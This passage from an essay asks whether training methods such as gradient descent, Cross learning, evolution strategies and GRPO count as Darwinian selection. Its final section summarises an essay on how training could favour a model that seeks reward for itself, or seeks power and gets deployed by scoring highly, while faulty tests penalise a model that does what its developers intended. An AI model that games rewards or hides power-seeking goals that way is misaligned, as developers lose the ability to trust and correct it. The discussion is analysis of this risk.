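where the sum runs over all the agents alive at the next step, including $i$, and $k$ is the fraction of genes that two agents share. An agent living alongside an exact copy of itself and one agent that shares half its genes would receive 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. When an agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist in future, with later copies counting for less.

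They tried this in two grid worlds where agents gather food, attack each other and reproduce. In the asexual world, five founders each carry a different single gene and have offspring identical to themselves. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and attacks within families became common. Later they learned to spare their relatives, which they could recognize because each agent observed its kinship with those nearby. Finally, old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill them and take their food. This fits the final reward, which depends on how well an agent's family does without it.

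The networks learned better policies by gradient descent on the reward, although the process looks like evolution by kin selection. Within an episode, a family could outbreed its rivals, and its members inherited both a gene and the policy that went with it. But each new training episode began with five founders again, and the computer drew their policies from the same five networks, even if a family using one of them had just died out.

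In the sexual world, each agent had 32 genes, half from each parent, but all agents used the same policy, so no gene could spread by giving its carriers a better one. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that future work encode the policy in the genes.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, in *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2022), used a similar measure of shared genes. Each agent's "inclusive" reward is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by the fraction of genes they share with it:

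$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j$$

The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$, so it changes the agent's inclusive reward by $hb - c$, whatever the partner does. An agent that maximizes this reward should therefore cooperate when $hb > c$. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a tendency to help relatives can spread if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. With $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, agents should cooperate with partners who share more than half their genes.

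They tested this on two networks. The first connected 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes. Agents couldn't see their opponents' genes but could tell opponents apart, and they learned a separate response to each. The agents came to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded $c/b$, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected.

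In the second network, agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. The network had eight communities of eight genetically identical agents, and each agent had nine connections on average. Cooperation was more common when the benefit $b$ was large relative to the cost $c$ and when most connections stayed within communities. This also fits Hamilton's rule. If connections ignored community boundaries, an agent would share about 49% of its genes with its average neighbor, so cooperation would satisfy the rule on average only if $b$ were more than about twice $c$. If connections between communities were a tenth as likely as connections within them, the average would be about 75%, and $b$ would only have to exceed about 1.3 times $c$. Some cooperation also appeared without the inclusive reward, so the reward can't explain all of it.

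*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), by the same three researchers, presents the same two experiments, so it isn't a second confirmation. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is largely built in, because the reward already multiplies the partner's payoff by $h$. The first experiment shows that simple learners can find the behavior this reward favors, but not that selection would produce it, since nobody copied an agent and the genes never changed.

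The simple threshold also depends on the payoffs. In this version of the game, the cost and benefit of cooperating are the same whatever the partner does, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they depend on the partner's move. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and its partner gains 3, so cooperating raises the inclusive reward only if they share more than two thirds of their genes. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 4, so they need to share only more than a quarter. Biologists can still apply a more general form of Hamilton's rule here by using statistical averages for $b$ and $c$.

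Rosseau and colleagues plan to add reproduction and mutation in a larger survival game. A mutation would create a new type of agent with its own policy identifier, so it could learn its own strategy. A set of genes could then spread because of how its carriers behave.

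## What separates a clear case of Darwinian selection from a marginal one?

The cells of a worker ant meet Lewontin's three conditions. They divide, the new cells resemble the old ones, and mutations make some divide faster than others. But the conditions don't explain why these cells never evolve anything as complex as an eye, when populations of animals have done so many times.

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the minimal sense, a Darwinian population is any collection of causally connected things that meets those conditions, as long as the variation helps cause the differences in reproduction. The ant's cells qualify. A paradigm case also has features that let selection build new and complex structures. A marginal case only partly meets the minimal conditions, for instance because it is unclear whether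 its members reproduce.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Kim Sterelny and the biologist David Queller each reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book, and he replied (Dennett, Sterelny and Queller 2011). All three liked that the book treats Darwinian selection as a matter of degree. Dennett compares asking whether a case is Darwinian to asking whether viruses are alive, which matters less than which features they share with bacteria and with us.

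### Five properties that come in degrees

Godfrey-Smith gives each property a letter and imagines scoring it from 0 to 1.

H is the fidelity of heredity, or how closely offspring resemble their parents. If H is very low, copying errors destroy useful changes faster than selection can accumulate them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. H can also be too high, because perfect copying produces no new variants.

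V is the abundance of variation. Some stretches of a species' DNA are the same in every individual, so selection cannot act on them until a mutation occurs.

α (alpha) is competition for places in the next generation, or how far one individual's success in reproducing reduces everyone else's. Suppose a pond can feed exactly 100 fish. Every place that one fish's young take is lost to the young of the others, so α is close to 1. For Lewontin's bacteria in surplus broth, α is close to 0, because the faster strain doesn't reduce the slower strain's numbers.

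C is the continuity, or smoothness, of the fitness landscape, a map on which similar individuals are close together and fitter ones are higher up. C is high if small changes to an individual make small changes to its fitness. Nilsson and Pelger's model of how eyes evolved assumes that each slight gain in sharpness brings a slight gain in fitness, so an eye can improve in small steps. On a rugged landscape, where C is low, a population can get stuck on a low hill because every small step leads down.

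S is the extent to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic features, meaning those an individual has regardless of what is around it. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other has a large family, the difference doesn't depend on intrinsic features. Location isn't intrinsic either, though it can be heritable and affect fitness. Possums in a safe valley leave more young, and the young tend to settle nearby, but the only possible result is that more possums live in the valley.

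As Burian explains in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a population changes by selection when the properties H, C and S are all high. If H is high but C and S are low, which individuals reproduce depends on their circumstances, and the population drifts. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a mistake to treat selection and drift as opposing forces, because a population can move gradually from one to the other.

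These criteria are all hard to quantify. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, uses C (continuity) as an example. Suppose we make ten small changes to an animal and record how much each one alters its expected number of offspring. In one population, every change alters that number by 2. In another, five changes have no effect and five alter it by 4. The average is 2 in both populations, but they would evolve very differently.

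Godfrey-Smith answers worries about measurement by scoring the properties only as high, intermediate or low, and by treating the scheme as an aid to thinking. O'Connor replies that rough scores don't help, because it isn't clear which of the two populations should get the higher score. More numbers would help, but they would make the scheme less simple, and simplicity is one of its main virtues.

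### What counts as reproducing

To measure any of these properties, we have to know when something has reproduced, which isn't always obvious. When a strawberry plant sends out a runner and what looks like a new plant grows from it, we could say that the first plant has reproduced or that it has just got bigger.

An exact copy of a weight file can still be an offspring, for the same reason that a genetically identical organism can. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that dandelions grown from asexual seeds are all parts of one scattered dandelion, because they have the same genes. Godfrey-Smith objects that, by this standard, bacteria don't reproduce when they divide. That would lead to the absurd conclusion that a strain that outgrew another because it could resist a toxin was not under selection.

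*Individuals*, a chapter of *Philosophy of Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2014), divides reproducers into three kinds. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends on machinery outside itself. A collective reproducer is made of parts that can themselves reproduce, as an animal is made of cells.

Collective reproducers are the hardest to identify, because the parts might be reproducing without the whole doing so. Godfrey-Smith looks for three marks:

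- A bottleneck (B) is a narrow stage between generations, such as a single fertilized egg. The whole body grows from that one cell, so a small mutation in it can have effects everywhere.
- A germ line (G) is a set of parts that specialize in reproduction. Human egg and sperm cells can give rise to a new human, but skin cells can't. In a honeybee colony, the queen and the drones reproduce and the workers don't.
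- Integration (I) is the extent to which the parts divide up the work and depend on one another.

Humans score high on all three marks, while a buffalo herd scores low. When a growing herd splits, each half starts with many animals, there is no special breeding caste, and the buffalo don't divide up much work. So it is more natural to say that the buffalo have reproduced than that the herd has. Without the three marks, it would be hard to explain why we don't also say that a human's cells have reproduced rather than the human.

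Sponges are somewhere in between. A sponge can grow from a fertilized egg, a bottleneck of one cell, or regrow from a broken-off piece containing many cells, so its B score depends on how it reproduces. Its G score is low because sponges don't set aside a germ line early in life and some of their ordinary working cells can turn into eggs or sperm. Godfrey-Smith notes that biologists usually consider sponges integrated enough to be organisms.

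The three marks don't help with bacteria or viruses, because neither is made of simple reproducers. We can apply the five properties to them directly. Bacteria copy their DNA accurately, produce plenty of mutants and often compete for food, so they can easily be a paradigm case. Viruses can be one too, although they can't reproduce without a cell.

### How a whole can suppress selection among its parts

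A bottleneck and a germ line also weaken selection among the parts. The cells in a human body vary very little genetically because they all came from one egg. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new point mutations per cell division, so two cells that are each 40 divisions from their common ancestor would differ at about 144 of the six billion letters in their genome.

The germ line limits the effect of the remaining differences between cells. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbors leaves no descendants in the next generation of humans. Whether a cell ends up in the germ line depends largely on where it was in the embryo, so S is low for cells. Godfrey-Smith says that the evolution of animals partly "de-Darwinized" their cells, though this suppression can fail, as it does in cancer.

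The marks of a clear case tend to occur together. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compares many species and reports that those with a strict single-cell bottleneck are more likely to set aside a germ line early. Bottlenecks were not significantly linked to the number of cells or cell types, so they may promote complexity only indirectly, by making an early germ line possible.

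Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015) question whether the marks work as a general test. They point to biofilms, layers of microbes that can contain several species. Biofilms don't form unified lineages or have much division of reproductive labor, but Ereshefsky and Pedroso suggest they are evolutionary individuals anyway. If so, the usual requirements are too closely modeled on animals and plants.

Groups can also get Darwinian properties from their surroundings. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* gives the example of cells growing around reeds in a pond. The spacing of the reeds can keep the groups apart even if the cells have no trait that does so. A computer program could do something similar for a set of agents by always saving and copying them together.

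### Objections from Sterelny, Queller and Dennett

Sterelny mainly objects that some adaptations don't belong to any single reproducer. Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. This elaborate arrangement clearly evolved, but the partnership doesn't reproduce. The trees and ants reproduce separately, and a young tree's ants needn't come from its parent's ants. So a marginal case can have adaptations as impressive as those of a paradigm case. Sterelny thinks Dawkins's scheme handles such cases better, because a vehicle doesn't need to have offspring.

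Godfrey-Smith replies that two ordinary populations evolved here, each as part of the other's environment, and produced the partnership. The partnership isn't a unit of selection because it doesn't reproduce, but it could become one if the ants started moving into their own tree's offspring. This reply is convincing, and it applies to learning agents too. Two agents that train together may adapt closely to each other even if no program copies them as a pair.

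Sterelny also doubts that intrinsic features are as important as S implies. A beaver does better if it has a deep, well-protected lodge, but the lodge isn't an intrinsic feature of the beaver. Even the tendency to build may not be wholly intrinsic in some animals, because they may not carry a complete plan in their heads and may instead be prompted by each stage of a half-built nest to take the next step. Sterelny suggests that it matters whether the causes of the resemblance between parents and offspring are intrinsic, not whether the traits themselves are.

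Godfrey-Smith responds to another of Sterelny's examples, a courtship display in which each bird's move prompts its partner's next one. He argues that evolution has produced two sets of responses that fit together, much like the ants and the acacias, and that no bird has the whole display as a trait.

Queller argues that genes have all five properties, just as organisms do. To make genes countable, Queller treats each variable position in the DNA, usually a single letter, as a gene, and all the copies at that position as one population. Godfrey-Smith replies that these would be poor examples of Darwinian populations:

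- Their members come in only four types (A, C, G and T), so nothing new can appear once all four are present.
- It hardly makes sense to ask whether small changes have small effects, because there is almost nothing between one letter and another.
- S is low, because a letter's success depends so much on the other letters around it.

Longer stretches of DNA score higher on C and S, but it is unclear where one gene ends and the next begins. A single weight in a neural network raises a similar problem. It can take far more values than the four possible for a DNA base, but its effect depends on the other weights, and if a program copies only whole files, all the weights in a file are copied or discarded together.

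Queller also thought that Godfrey-Smith considered scaffolded reproducers less Darwinian than others. He objected that cowbirds rely on other species to raise their young and still evolve perfectly well. Godfrey-Smith replied that Queller had misunderstood him, since HIV is a scaffolded reproducer and a paradigm case of evolution. Its ability to reproduce is fragile because it needs the right scaffolding, but selection can be as strong as ever while the scaffolding is there.

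Dennett argues that reproduction is the transmission of information. Suppose a computer reads a couple's genomes and mixes them as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory then builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Dennett says the child is the couple's offspring, even though they passed on only information. Godfrey-Smith agrees about the child but not that reproduction is the transmission of information. In his view, computers can help with a task that isn't essentially about information, and what matters is that structure in the parents causes similar structure in the offspring. This dispute makes little difference for weight files, because both philosophers accept that a line of descent can run through a computer.

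They also disagree about whether biologists should always ask who benefits. Godfrey-Smith cites a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli with two genes, A and B. Each makes its carriers produce a chemical that helps others, but producing it lowers the carriers' own fitness. Having both genes is lethal. If carriers of A meet carriers of B, and non-producers meet one another, both genes can spread, even though carriers of A never help other carriers of A. Anyone who thinks of genes as selfish, and so assumes that a gene for helping must benefit from its own carriers' help, would wrongly expect the helpers to die out.

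### Which individuals belong to one population?

Godfrey-Smith uses α partly to decide which individuals form a population, but a population defined by competition doesn't always have a clear boundary. In Sterelny's example, a tree in a large forest competes with its neighbors, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other.

In *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, Stencel (2016) concludes that each individual has its own population, made up of all the reproducers that affect its survival and reproduction. These populations overlap, change over time and can include several species. If cats and chimpanzees needed the same scarce bananas, for example, they would belong to one population.

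Matthewson (2015), in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that reproductive competition is essential but argues for another requirement, drawn from the geneticist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability, which is roughly whether one organism's descendants could take over the place of another's. This requirement would probably exclude Stencel's cats, because kittens could eat the chimpanzees' bananas but couldn't take over a chimpanzee's role in its troop.

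In *How the Concept of 'Population' Resolves Concepts of 'Environment'*, Millstein (2014) defends a rival view that defines populations by causal interactions. The population's boundaries then determine how far the environment extends, so sharing a habitat isn't enough to make a population. Similarly, two training runs aren't a population just because they share a server. If neither run affects the other, they don't compete.

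### Questions to ask about training code

Each property can be turned into a question about what a training program does. The last three apply only to teams and other groups.

| Property | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| H | Is the copy exact? | Compare parent and copy right after copying, and again after more training |
| V | What makes the agents differ, and does it continue? | Look for different random starts, different data, or changes made to copies |
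| α | Who fills a freed slot? | Find out what limits the number of agents and what happens after a deletion |
| C | Do small changes to an agent have small effects on how often it is copied? | Alter its weights slightly, then repeat the scoring and copying |
| S | Does a high score come from the weights or from lucky opponents? | Score all the agents against the same opponents |
| B | How many agents does a new group start from? | Count the files that the program loads to start it |
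| G | Can any member help found a new group, or only some? | See which members' files the program can copy into one |
| I | Do the members depend on one another? | Replace one with an outsider and score the group again |

H may differ from one part of an agent to another. A program might copy the weights exactly, change the learning rate and discard the memory of the last episode. A single score for H would hide this variation, much as O'Connor's average hides the difference between two landscapes.

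To assess α, suppose a program runs eight agents and deletes the worst. If it fills the slot with a copy of another agent, the agents are competing for places. If it fills the slot with a new agent that has random weights, no survivor has gained a descendant. If it leaves the slot empty, it is only culling.

C depends on the copying rule as well as the task. If the program copies only the top scorer, an agent that raises its score by 0.01 and moves from second place to first goes from no copies to all of them. The fitness landscape then has a sharp jump, even if the scores change smoothly.

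To see how S works, suppose agent P scores 9 against weak opponents and agent Q scores 6 against strong ones, so the program copies P. When the engineers swap the opponents, P scores 4 against the strong ones and Q scores 11 against the weak ones. Q is better against both, so the program copied P only because P had faced weaker opponents. S can still be high if an agent does well only against certain opponents. As long as all the agents face the same opponents and play enough games to average out luck, differences in their scores come from the agents themselves.

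We first need to know whether the program makes a second agent or only changes the one it has. Godfrey-Smith contrasts reproduction with metamorphosis. One caterpillar can become only one butterfly, so metamorphosis replaces individuals without multiplying them. If no member of a population multiplies, members can differ in fitness only if some leave no successor, and each such loss shrinks the population.

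## Does gradient descent on a single policy count as selection?

Training one policy by gradient descent looks more like metamorphosis than reproduction, because each update overwrites the policy's own weights without eliminating a competing policy. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection concern differences between members of a population, and here the population has only one member.

The Price equation gives the same result. Its selection term is a covariance, which is always zero for a single agent, so the entire change counts as transmission. If we treat each updated policy as the offspring of the one before it, we get a lineage in which every policy has exactly one offspring, whatever its reward.

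Some programs copy a lone learner's weights. A deep Q-network learns partly from the predictions of a second, frozen network, and at intervals the program overwrites the frozen network with the learner's current weights. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* likens this copying to the inheritance of acquired traits. But the program makes the copy even if the learner has got worse, so better performance doesn't lead to more copies.

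Therefore, if gradient descent on a single policy is a form of selection, the unit of selection has to be something smaller than the policy. It could be the actions the policy chooses between, its individual responses during training, or dispositions inside the network.

### A policy as a population of actions

If an agent takes action A 40% of the time and action B 60% of the time, we can picture its policy as a population in which 40% of the members are type A and 60% are type B. Borgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that, under a simple learning rule taken in very small steps, the action probabilities follow the equation that biologists use to describe how competing types spread or decline.

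The rule is known as Cross learning. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent takes action $j$ and receives reward $r$, the probability of $j$ rises and the probability of every other action $i$ falls:

$$\pi_j \leftarrow \pi_j + \alpha r(1-\pi_j), \qquad \pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i - \alpha r \pi_i$$

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.8, action B always gives 0.3, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the agent takes A, the probability of A rises from 0.4 to 0.448. If it takes B, the probability of A falls to 0.388, because even a small reward makes the action that produced it more likely. The agent takes A 40% of the time, so the new probability is on average (0.4 × 0.448) + (0.6 × 0.388) = 0.412.

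The general case works the same way. With probability $\pi_i$ the agent takes action $i$, which raises $\pi_i$ by $\alpha r_i(1-\pi_i)$. With probability $\pi_j$ it takes some other action $j$, which lowers $\pi_i$ by $\alpha r_j\pi_i$. The average change is therefore

$$E(\Delta\pi_i) = \alpha\pi_i\Big[r_i(1-\pi_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j r_j\Big] = \alpha\pi_i(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. In the example $\bar{r}$ is 0.5, and 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) gives 0.012, as before. Dividing by $\alpha$ and letting the steps shrink towards zero turns this into the replicator equation:

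$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i(r_i - \bar{r})$$

A biologist would read $\pi_i$ as a type's share of the population and $r_i$ as its fitness, so that a type's share grows when its fitness is above average. Suppose a population has 400 organisms of type A and 600 of type B, and each A adds 0.08 of an organism on average while each B adds 0.03. The population then has 432 As and 618 Bs, and the share of As has risen from 40% to 41.1%. The learner's average was 41.2%, and this small gap disappears as the steps get smaller.

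A survey by Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues maps learning onto evolution by treating an action as a type, a reward as fitness and an agent as a whole population. This answers the objection that a single policy has nothing to compete with, because its actions compete with each other.

The translation also helps predict how policies change during training. When Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step size of 0.001, the learners' policies closely followed the paths that the replicator equation predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners drifted towards defection. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the two policies circled around an even mix without settling on it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that the reward curve can be flat while policies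 circle, so an engineer could easily think training had finished.

The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) extend the comparison to language models in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They suggest imagining a model's learning weights as the proportions of individuals that produce each response. A successful response gains weight, just as a successful type gains members. They think the likeness between language models and units of selection is therefore more than superficial.

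### Selection by consequences

Psychologists made a similar comparison long before they had these equations. In 1981 B. F. Skinner claimed that natural selection and reinforcement were two instances of one causal principle, which he called selection by consequences. When a rat presses a lever in various ways and some of them bring food, it comes to press in those ways more often. Learning in which a behavior's consequences change how often it occurs is called operant learning.

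David Hull, who had proposed the interactor, later worked with the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavior analyst Sigrid Glenn on a single definition of selection meant to cover biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning. Their *A General Account of Selection* (2001) defines selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, arranged so that the interaction makes some things replicate more than others.

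The interactor is easy to find in the rat's case, because the press moves the lever and brings the food. The replicator is much harder to find. A press is over once the rat lets go, so whatever connects it to later presses must be in the rat's nervous system. If food strengthens a connection there, the rat has one stronger connection rather than two.

*The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement* (Borgstede and Eggert, 2021) avoids this difficulty by not requiring behaviors to reproduce. William Baum had applied the Price equation directly to behaviors, treating one set of trials as the parents of a later set. Borgstede and Eggert objected that this left unclear how a "parent" behavior produces its "offspring". In their model, the unit is the whole animal, which counts as its own offspring if it survives.

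They then look at how the animal's behavior varies from one episode to the next. For an animal with fitness $w$ and average behavior $b$, the model gives

$$w\,\Delta b = \beta\,\text{Cov}(p,b) + \delta$$

Here $p$ is something that predicts fitness, such as food, and $\beta$ is how much fitness rises with each unit of it. The last term, $\delta$, covers changes with other causes. Suppose an animal spends 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its time at one feeding site in four successive episodes, and finds 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of food. The covariance is 0.25. If each unit of food adds 0.1 to fitness, the first term is 0.025, so the animal should spend more of its time at that site.

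But this covariance plays a different role from the one in the Price equation for a population. If agents that cooperate more leave more copies, average cooperation among the copies rises by arithmetic, unless something during transmission cancels the increase. When an animal finds more food on days it visits a certain site, that covariance alone doesn't determine where it will go tomorrow. The animal has to learn, and the model assumes that it does. The equation gives the direction in which a well-adapted learner should move, but it doesn't supply the copying that would make the movement selection.

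### Taking away the variation

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* covers far more ground. In it, the biologist Steven Frank writes natural selection, ordinary gradient descent and most other learning algorithms in one form:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\mathbf{f}$ is the force pushing towards better performance, $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far that force moves each parameter, $\mathbf{b}$ contains other systematic influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise.

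Selection and gradient descent can share a form. In a population whose members differ in one weight, the selection term of the Price equation equals the variance of that weight multiplied by the slope of fitness on it. If the variance is 0.1 and the slope is 0.5, selection raises the mean weight by 0.05. For a single policy, one step of gradient descent changes the weight by the step size multiplied by the slope of performance on the weight. If the step size is 0.1 and the slope is 0.5, the weight also rises by 0.05.

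Frank gets from the population case to the single-point case by letting all members of the population converge on the same point. The slope across the population then becomes the gradient at that point. The variance also shrinks to zero, which would stop selection, so another quantity has to replace it in the formula. For gradient descent, that quantity is the step size.

In the population, the 0.1 measures how much the members differ, whereas for the single policy it is a setting that an engineer chose. Selection could not change a weight that every member of the population shared, but gradient descent can move a policy in a direction in which no variant exists. The substitution that makes the two formulas match therefore removes the first of Lewontin's conditions.

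Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, and acknowledges that a single updated vector has no underlying distribution of variants. He does suggest that stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients from a sample of training examples, is in effect a "quasi-population" method. But every example in that sample is applied to the same policy, so there is no variation among policies for selection to act on.

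### Why the same equation is not enough

The replicator equation describes how shares change without specifying the mechanism. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes several learning schemes that all lead to this equation, apart from differences in speed. Some keep a running score for each action, while others adjust the action probabilities directly. If such different mechanisms follow the same equation, we can't infer from the equation that anything is reproducing.

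Garrido-Merchán's monograph carefully separates identities, exact mathematical reductions and mere analogies, and it treats the link between Cross learning and the replicator equation as an exact limit. It calls differential reproduction a "biological metaphor" and does not use it. Borgers and Sarin presented their theorem as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory. They were showing that economists could use the equation where nothing reproduces, which is nearly the opposite of showing that learners contain reproducing populations.

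A learner could contain an actual population, such as 100 slips of paper, 40 marked A and 60 marked B, from which it draws one at random whenever it has to act. From time to time it compares two slips and replaces the less successful one with a copy of the other. The slips vary, their copies inherit their marks, and the marks affect how many copies each slip leaves, so the slips meet Lewontin's conditions. A learner that stores only the number 0.4, its probability of choosing A, has no such population.

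Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, studied a mathematical version of the learner with slips. The title comes from Borgers and Sarin's remark that several ways of behaving compete for attention in a person's mind. In the model, two ideas from one player's mind are each played against the same idea from an opponent's mind, and one replaces the other with a probability that depends on their payoffs. With infinitely many ideas, the average behavior matches a standard equation for learners who gradually forget. In that equation, forgetting pushes the player back towards trying every action, so no action in use ever disappears.

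With a finite number of ideas, one can disappear by chance and never come back, so the two learners can follow the same equation and still behave differently. Nicole and colleagues note that this permanent loss also distinguishes their model from the usual models of mutation and selection, in which mutation can bring back a lost type.

The ordinary policy gradient doesn't even follow the same equation. Consider the rule from the toy case earlier, in which each action has its own parameter, and let $p$ be the probability of A. The average update raises A's parameter by $\alpha p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$ and lowers B's by the same amount. A small change in the gap between the parameters changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. So the average change in $p$ is approximately

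$$2\alpha p^2(1-p)^2(r_A - r_B)$$

For Cross learning, the expected change in $p$, the probability of action A, is $\alpha p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the actions' expected rewards. The policy gradient's change is smaller by a factor of $2p(1-p)$, which is a half when the actions are equally likely but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 1%. A rare but better action grows far more slowly under the policy gradient than a rare but fitter type would under the replicator equation, because its growth relative to its current probability falls as it gets rarer. Large neural networks depart further from the replicator equation, since the same weights affect many actions in many situations.

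Another question is where new types come from. *Selectionist and Evolutionary Approaches to Brain Function* (2012), by Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and Phil Husbands, reviewed theories in which the brain strengthens some of its synapses or groups of neurons at the expense of others. All of these theories fitted the Price equation, but the paper classed most of them as selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because they contained no replicators that passed information to their copies with heritable variation.

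Cross learning is selectionist by this distinction. Its list of actions is fixed, and an action with zero probability stays at zero because the equation multiplies everything by $\pi_i$. Q-learning with random exploration adds a term that Bloembergen and colleagues compare to mutation, but this term only makes the policy try its existing actions more evenly and can't add new ones to the list.

### Many perturbed copies, one successor

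Evolution strategies are a harder case, because they do make copies. Engineers use them when they can score a policy but can't calculate a gradient. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the current parameters, scores each one, and uses the results to produce a single new set of parameters. It then repeats the process with the new set.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, with a value of 2.0. The program makes four copies with values of 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, which score 1, 2, 3 and 4. It then averages the four values, weighting them by score at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, to get a new value of 2.07.

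If we treat these contributions as shares of parenthood, the Price equation attributes the entire rise of 0.07 to selection. The copies had an average value of 2.0, those with higher values contributed more, and nothing else changed the result. But Okasha's version, which uses the offspring's trait instead of the parent's, attributes the entire rise to transmission. All four copies have the same offspring, so its trait can't covary with anything, and selection contributes zero.

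The disagreement arises because the four copies are merged into one successor. Each copy affects the successor. If the top scorer's value had been 2.3 instead of 2.2, with the same score, the successor's value would have been 2.11. In that respect, the successor is like a child whose four parents contribute unequally. But heritability requires differences between parents to reappear as differences between their offspring, which can't happen when the four parents have only one child between them.

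A small change to the program would remove the problem. If it kept only the copy with a value of 2.2, the next four copies would all descend from that one and be scattered around 2.2. If it kept the copy with a value of 1.8 instead, they would be scattered around 1.8. This would be selection in the ordinary sense, though each generation would have a single parent. When the program merges the copies, it makes sense to say that selection acts for one round, on differences that the merging then erases.

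*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* describes CMA-ES, a popular and more elaborate version that ranks the copies and gives the best ones more influence over the new center. CMA-ES also learns how widely to scatter copies in each direction, which maintains variation. In a biological population, strong selection tends to use up variation, and mutation may take a long time to restore it.

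As the scatter of copies gets narrower, the direction calculated from their scores approaches the direction of the gradient. An evolution strategy and gradient descent could then move a policy to almost the same place, even though only the evolution strategy scored rival copies along the way. By comparing the finished policies, we couldn't necessarily tell which method had used selection.

### Groups of sampled answers

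Group relative policy optimization, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, resembles an evolution strategy, but it compares several answers from one language model rather than several variants of the model. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program scores each answer and compares the score with the group's average. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the better ones more likely and answers like the worse ones less likely.

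All the answers come from the same weights, so no policy is competing with another. The answers are better candidates for what is selected, because they vary and their differences affect their scores. A later answer may also resemble an earlier one partly because the earlier one scored well, which comes close to Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate. On this view, answers would be scaffolded reproducers, and the network would be the machinery that copies them.

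Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives the correct answer a weight of +0.75 and each of the others a weight of −0.25. (In practice, the program usually rescales these weights.) The update then pushes the model towards the correct answer and away from the wrong ones. The negative weights differ from an organism's number of offspring, which can't fall below zero.

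Suppose that all four answers are correct. Every weight is then zero, so the answers leave the model unchanged and have no effect on what it produces next. An answer can influence later ones only if the scores in its group differ, whereas four equally fit bacteria would still be the ancestors of the next generation.

A new answer's parents are also hard to identify, because the answer depends on every update so far and on all the text the model learned from before those updates. To use the Price equation, we would have to divide credit for the answer among millions of earlier answers and documents, some of which would get negative shares.

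In one respect, sampled answers are closer to evolution than Cross learning is, because a model can compose an answer that nobody has written before. If that answer scores well, the next group of answers will vary around it. The set of possible answers is mathematically fixed, as is the set of possible DNA sequences of a given length, but both contain vastly more possibilities than have ever existed. Answers therefore have a good supply of new variation but lack a clear line of descent.

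### Selecting what goes on inside the network

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats cognitive patterns as the units of selection. These are computations within an AI that influence what it does. One example is a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash when it sees some. If reaching for trash earns a reward, training makes that action more likely and strengthens the circuits that led to it.

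The essay defines being selected as gaining influence over the AI's actions. We could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the probabilities of actions change. To predict which patterns will end up in control, we ask what actions each one leads to and whether those actions increase its later influence.

Suppose a coding model earns rewards for passing tests and for pleasing an automated grader. It might want reward for its own sake. It might want long-term power, and seek high rewards so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits that happen to suit the training tasks. All three kinds of model could earn the highest possible reward, so selection on behavior would favor them equally, even though they might act very differently after deployment. If some of the tests are faulty, a model that only wants to do what its developers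 intended will earn less than any of these three.

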